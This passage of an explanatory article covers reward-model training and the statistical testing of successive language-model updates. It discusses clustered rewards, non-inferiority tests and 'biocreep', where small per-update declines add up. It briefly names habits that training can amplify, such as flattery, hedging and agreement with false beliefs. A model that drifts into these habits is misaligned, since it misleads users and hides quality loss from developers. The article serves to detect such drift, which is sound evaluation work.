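The experiment is good evidence that clustering can limit a known side effect. But hedging was irrelevant only because the researchers designed the experiment that way. Clustering doesn't distinguish an irrelevant preference from a small improvement that matters. If one "probably" makes a trial summary more accurate, clustering may remove the reward for it too. The preference for hedging also may not have been slight, since the hedged answer won in every pair that tested it.

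### Training with real reward models

In a more realistic test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 60,000 prompts, using four public reward models and two strengths of the KL penalty. They ran each combination three times and tested the results on three benchmarks, for a total of 24 comparisons between original and clustered rewards. Clustered rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons and about the same in the other 14.

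The scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, suggest where the benefit comes from. The model scored 47.2 before this training.

| Reward model | Weak penalty: original → clustered | Strong penalty: original → clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 51.9 → 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 51.6 → 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 → 45.9 | 48.5 → 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 → 38.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |

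Clustering helped mainly by preventing damage. Training on ArmoRM's original scores cut the model's performance by more than half, and clustering recovered much of that loss. With the two Skywork models, clustering brought little or no improvement.

The count of 10 wins and no losses also looks better than it is. The fall from 51.6 to 33.4 counts as a tie because one of the three runs failed, which raised the standard deviation to 28.3. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that the same kind of failure occurs with the original rewards. But with only three runs, one standard deviation is a weak criterion for either a win or a loss.

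Clustering made training take about 15% longer. All the experiments used one base model and one training algorithm, GRPO. The three benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so they would not reveal a loss of subtlety in open-ended writing, where small improvements may matter most. It would also be useful to compare clustering with leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a change that requires no extra computation and removes one cause of the amplification.

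### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Better labels and coarser rewards don't guarantee that a new version of a model is as good as the last one, so developers still have to test it. Suppose 500 people compare a new version with the current one, and 49% prefer the new version. The 95% interval, 44.6% to 53.4%, includes 50%, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes 45%, which might be a serious loss. Lee recommends calling such a comparison underpowered, meaning it had too few judgments to detect the difference.

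To show that two versions are equivalent, a developer must first decide which differences are too small to matter, for example any preference rate between 45% and 55%. The whole interval must then lie within that range. If only a loss matters, the developer can use a non-inferiority test, which requires the lower end of the interval to be above 45%. Two equally good versions will pass this test 90% of the time with about 1,050 judgments. The 500 judgments in the example show neither a difference nor non-inferiority.

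Passing this test at every update is not enough. In medicine, researchers use non-inferiority trials to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, treatments can get steadily less effective even though every trial succeeds, a problem known as biocreep.

The same can happen to a language model. Suppose a developer releases ten updates, and 49% of people prefer each new version to the one before. The table assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and uses Lee's rule for the number of judgments.

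| Updates since the original | Share preferring the newest version to the original | Judgments needed to detect the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | about 26,300 |
| 3 | 47.0% | about 2,900 |
| 5 | 45.0% | about 1,060 |
| 10 | 40.1% | about 270 |

Detecting the loss from a single update takes almost 100 times as many judgments as detecting the total loss. If the developer collects 500 judgments per update and tests each update for a significant decline, there is about an even chance that none of the ten tests will show one.

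Larger samples don't solve the problem if each test compares a version only with the one before it. If each version's true win rate against the previous one is 49%, then with 5,000 judgments per update, every version would almost certainly pass a non-inferiority test with a limit of 45%. Yet the tenth version's win rate against the original would be well below that limit. If every update were only just good enough to pass, the tenth version would win about 12% of comparisons with the original.

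The losses don't always add up this way. Suppose that 2% of users dislike an update and always choose the old version, while everyone else is indifferent. The new version then wins 49% of the votes. If the same 2% dislike all ten updates, the last version will still win 49% against the original. If a different 2% dislike each one, it will win only 40%. Testing each update separately gives the same results in both cases, so only a comparison of the last version with the original can distinguish them.

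### Checks for a series of updates

A developer should therefore keep a fixed reference version available and compare each candidate with it as well as with the current version. For the comparison with the reference, current raters should judge new outputs from both versions on the same prompts, because raters' standards and users' requests change over time. In the example, about 1,060 judgments per check would give a 90% chance of detecting the decline by the fifth update. Checking after every update creates more chances for a false alarm, so each check needs a stricter significance level than a single test would.

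The original version may not remain a good reference. If the model improves until it wins 95% of comparisons with the original, a small decline will hardly change that rate, and detecting it will take about five times as many judgments as it would near 50%. The developer should then add the best version so far as a second reference. A candidate should replace that reference only after it has proved better, because accepting candidates that are merely "not much worse" can let biocreep start again.

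Setting a limit on the total loss is more practical than setting one for each update. If a developer decides that no version may fall below a 45% preference rate against the reference, the total loss can be at most 0.2 Bradley-Terry units. Spread evenly over ten updates, that is 0.02 per update, which corresponds to a preference rate of 49.5%. Detecting a loss that small in a single update would take about 105,000 judgments. Checking the total loss by comparing the latest version directly with the reference takes about 1,050 if the two are equally good. Once the total loss reaches the limit, the next update has to be an improvement.

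The choice of prompts affects how well these checks work. Lee finds that when a difference is spread over all kinds of prompts, sampling each kind in proportion to how common it is works about as well as any other way of distributing the judgments. If the difference is concentrated in a few kinds, it helps to test every kind briefly and use the remaining judgments on those with the clearest differences. Lee also recommends curated prompt sets, because results vary less between their prompts. These sets are useful for repeated checks, but they can miss a decline on requests they don't cover.

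Overall preference can also stay level while a particular habit grows, so developers should separately track known features such as hedging words, length, flattery and agreement with false beliefs. A program can count some of these without human raters, but developers still need to compare each new version with a fixed earlier one. Suppose a model mentions goblins in one answer in 1,000, and each update increases the rate by 10%. Detecting the change after one update would take about 2.2 million answers from each version. After ten updates, the rate would be 2.6 times the original, and detecting the change would take about 15,000 answers from each version.

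Counting only works for features that someone has thought to count. To find others, a developer can compare large samples from the reference and the latest version, looking for words and phrases that have become much more common. Experienced testers should also compare the two versions and report anything that seems odd, even if they can't say which version is better.
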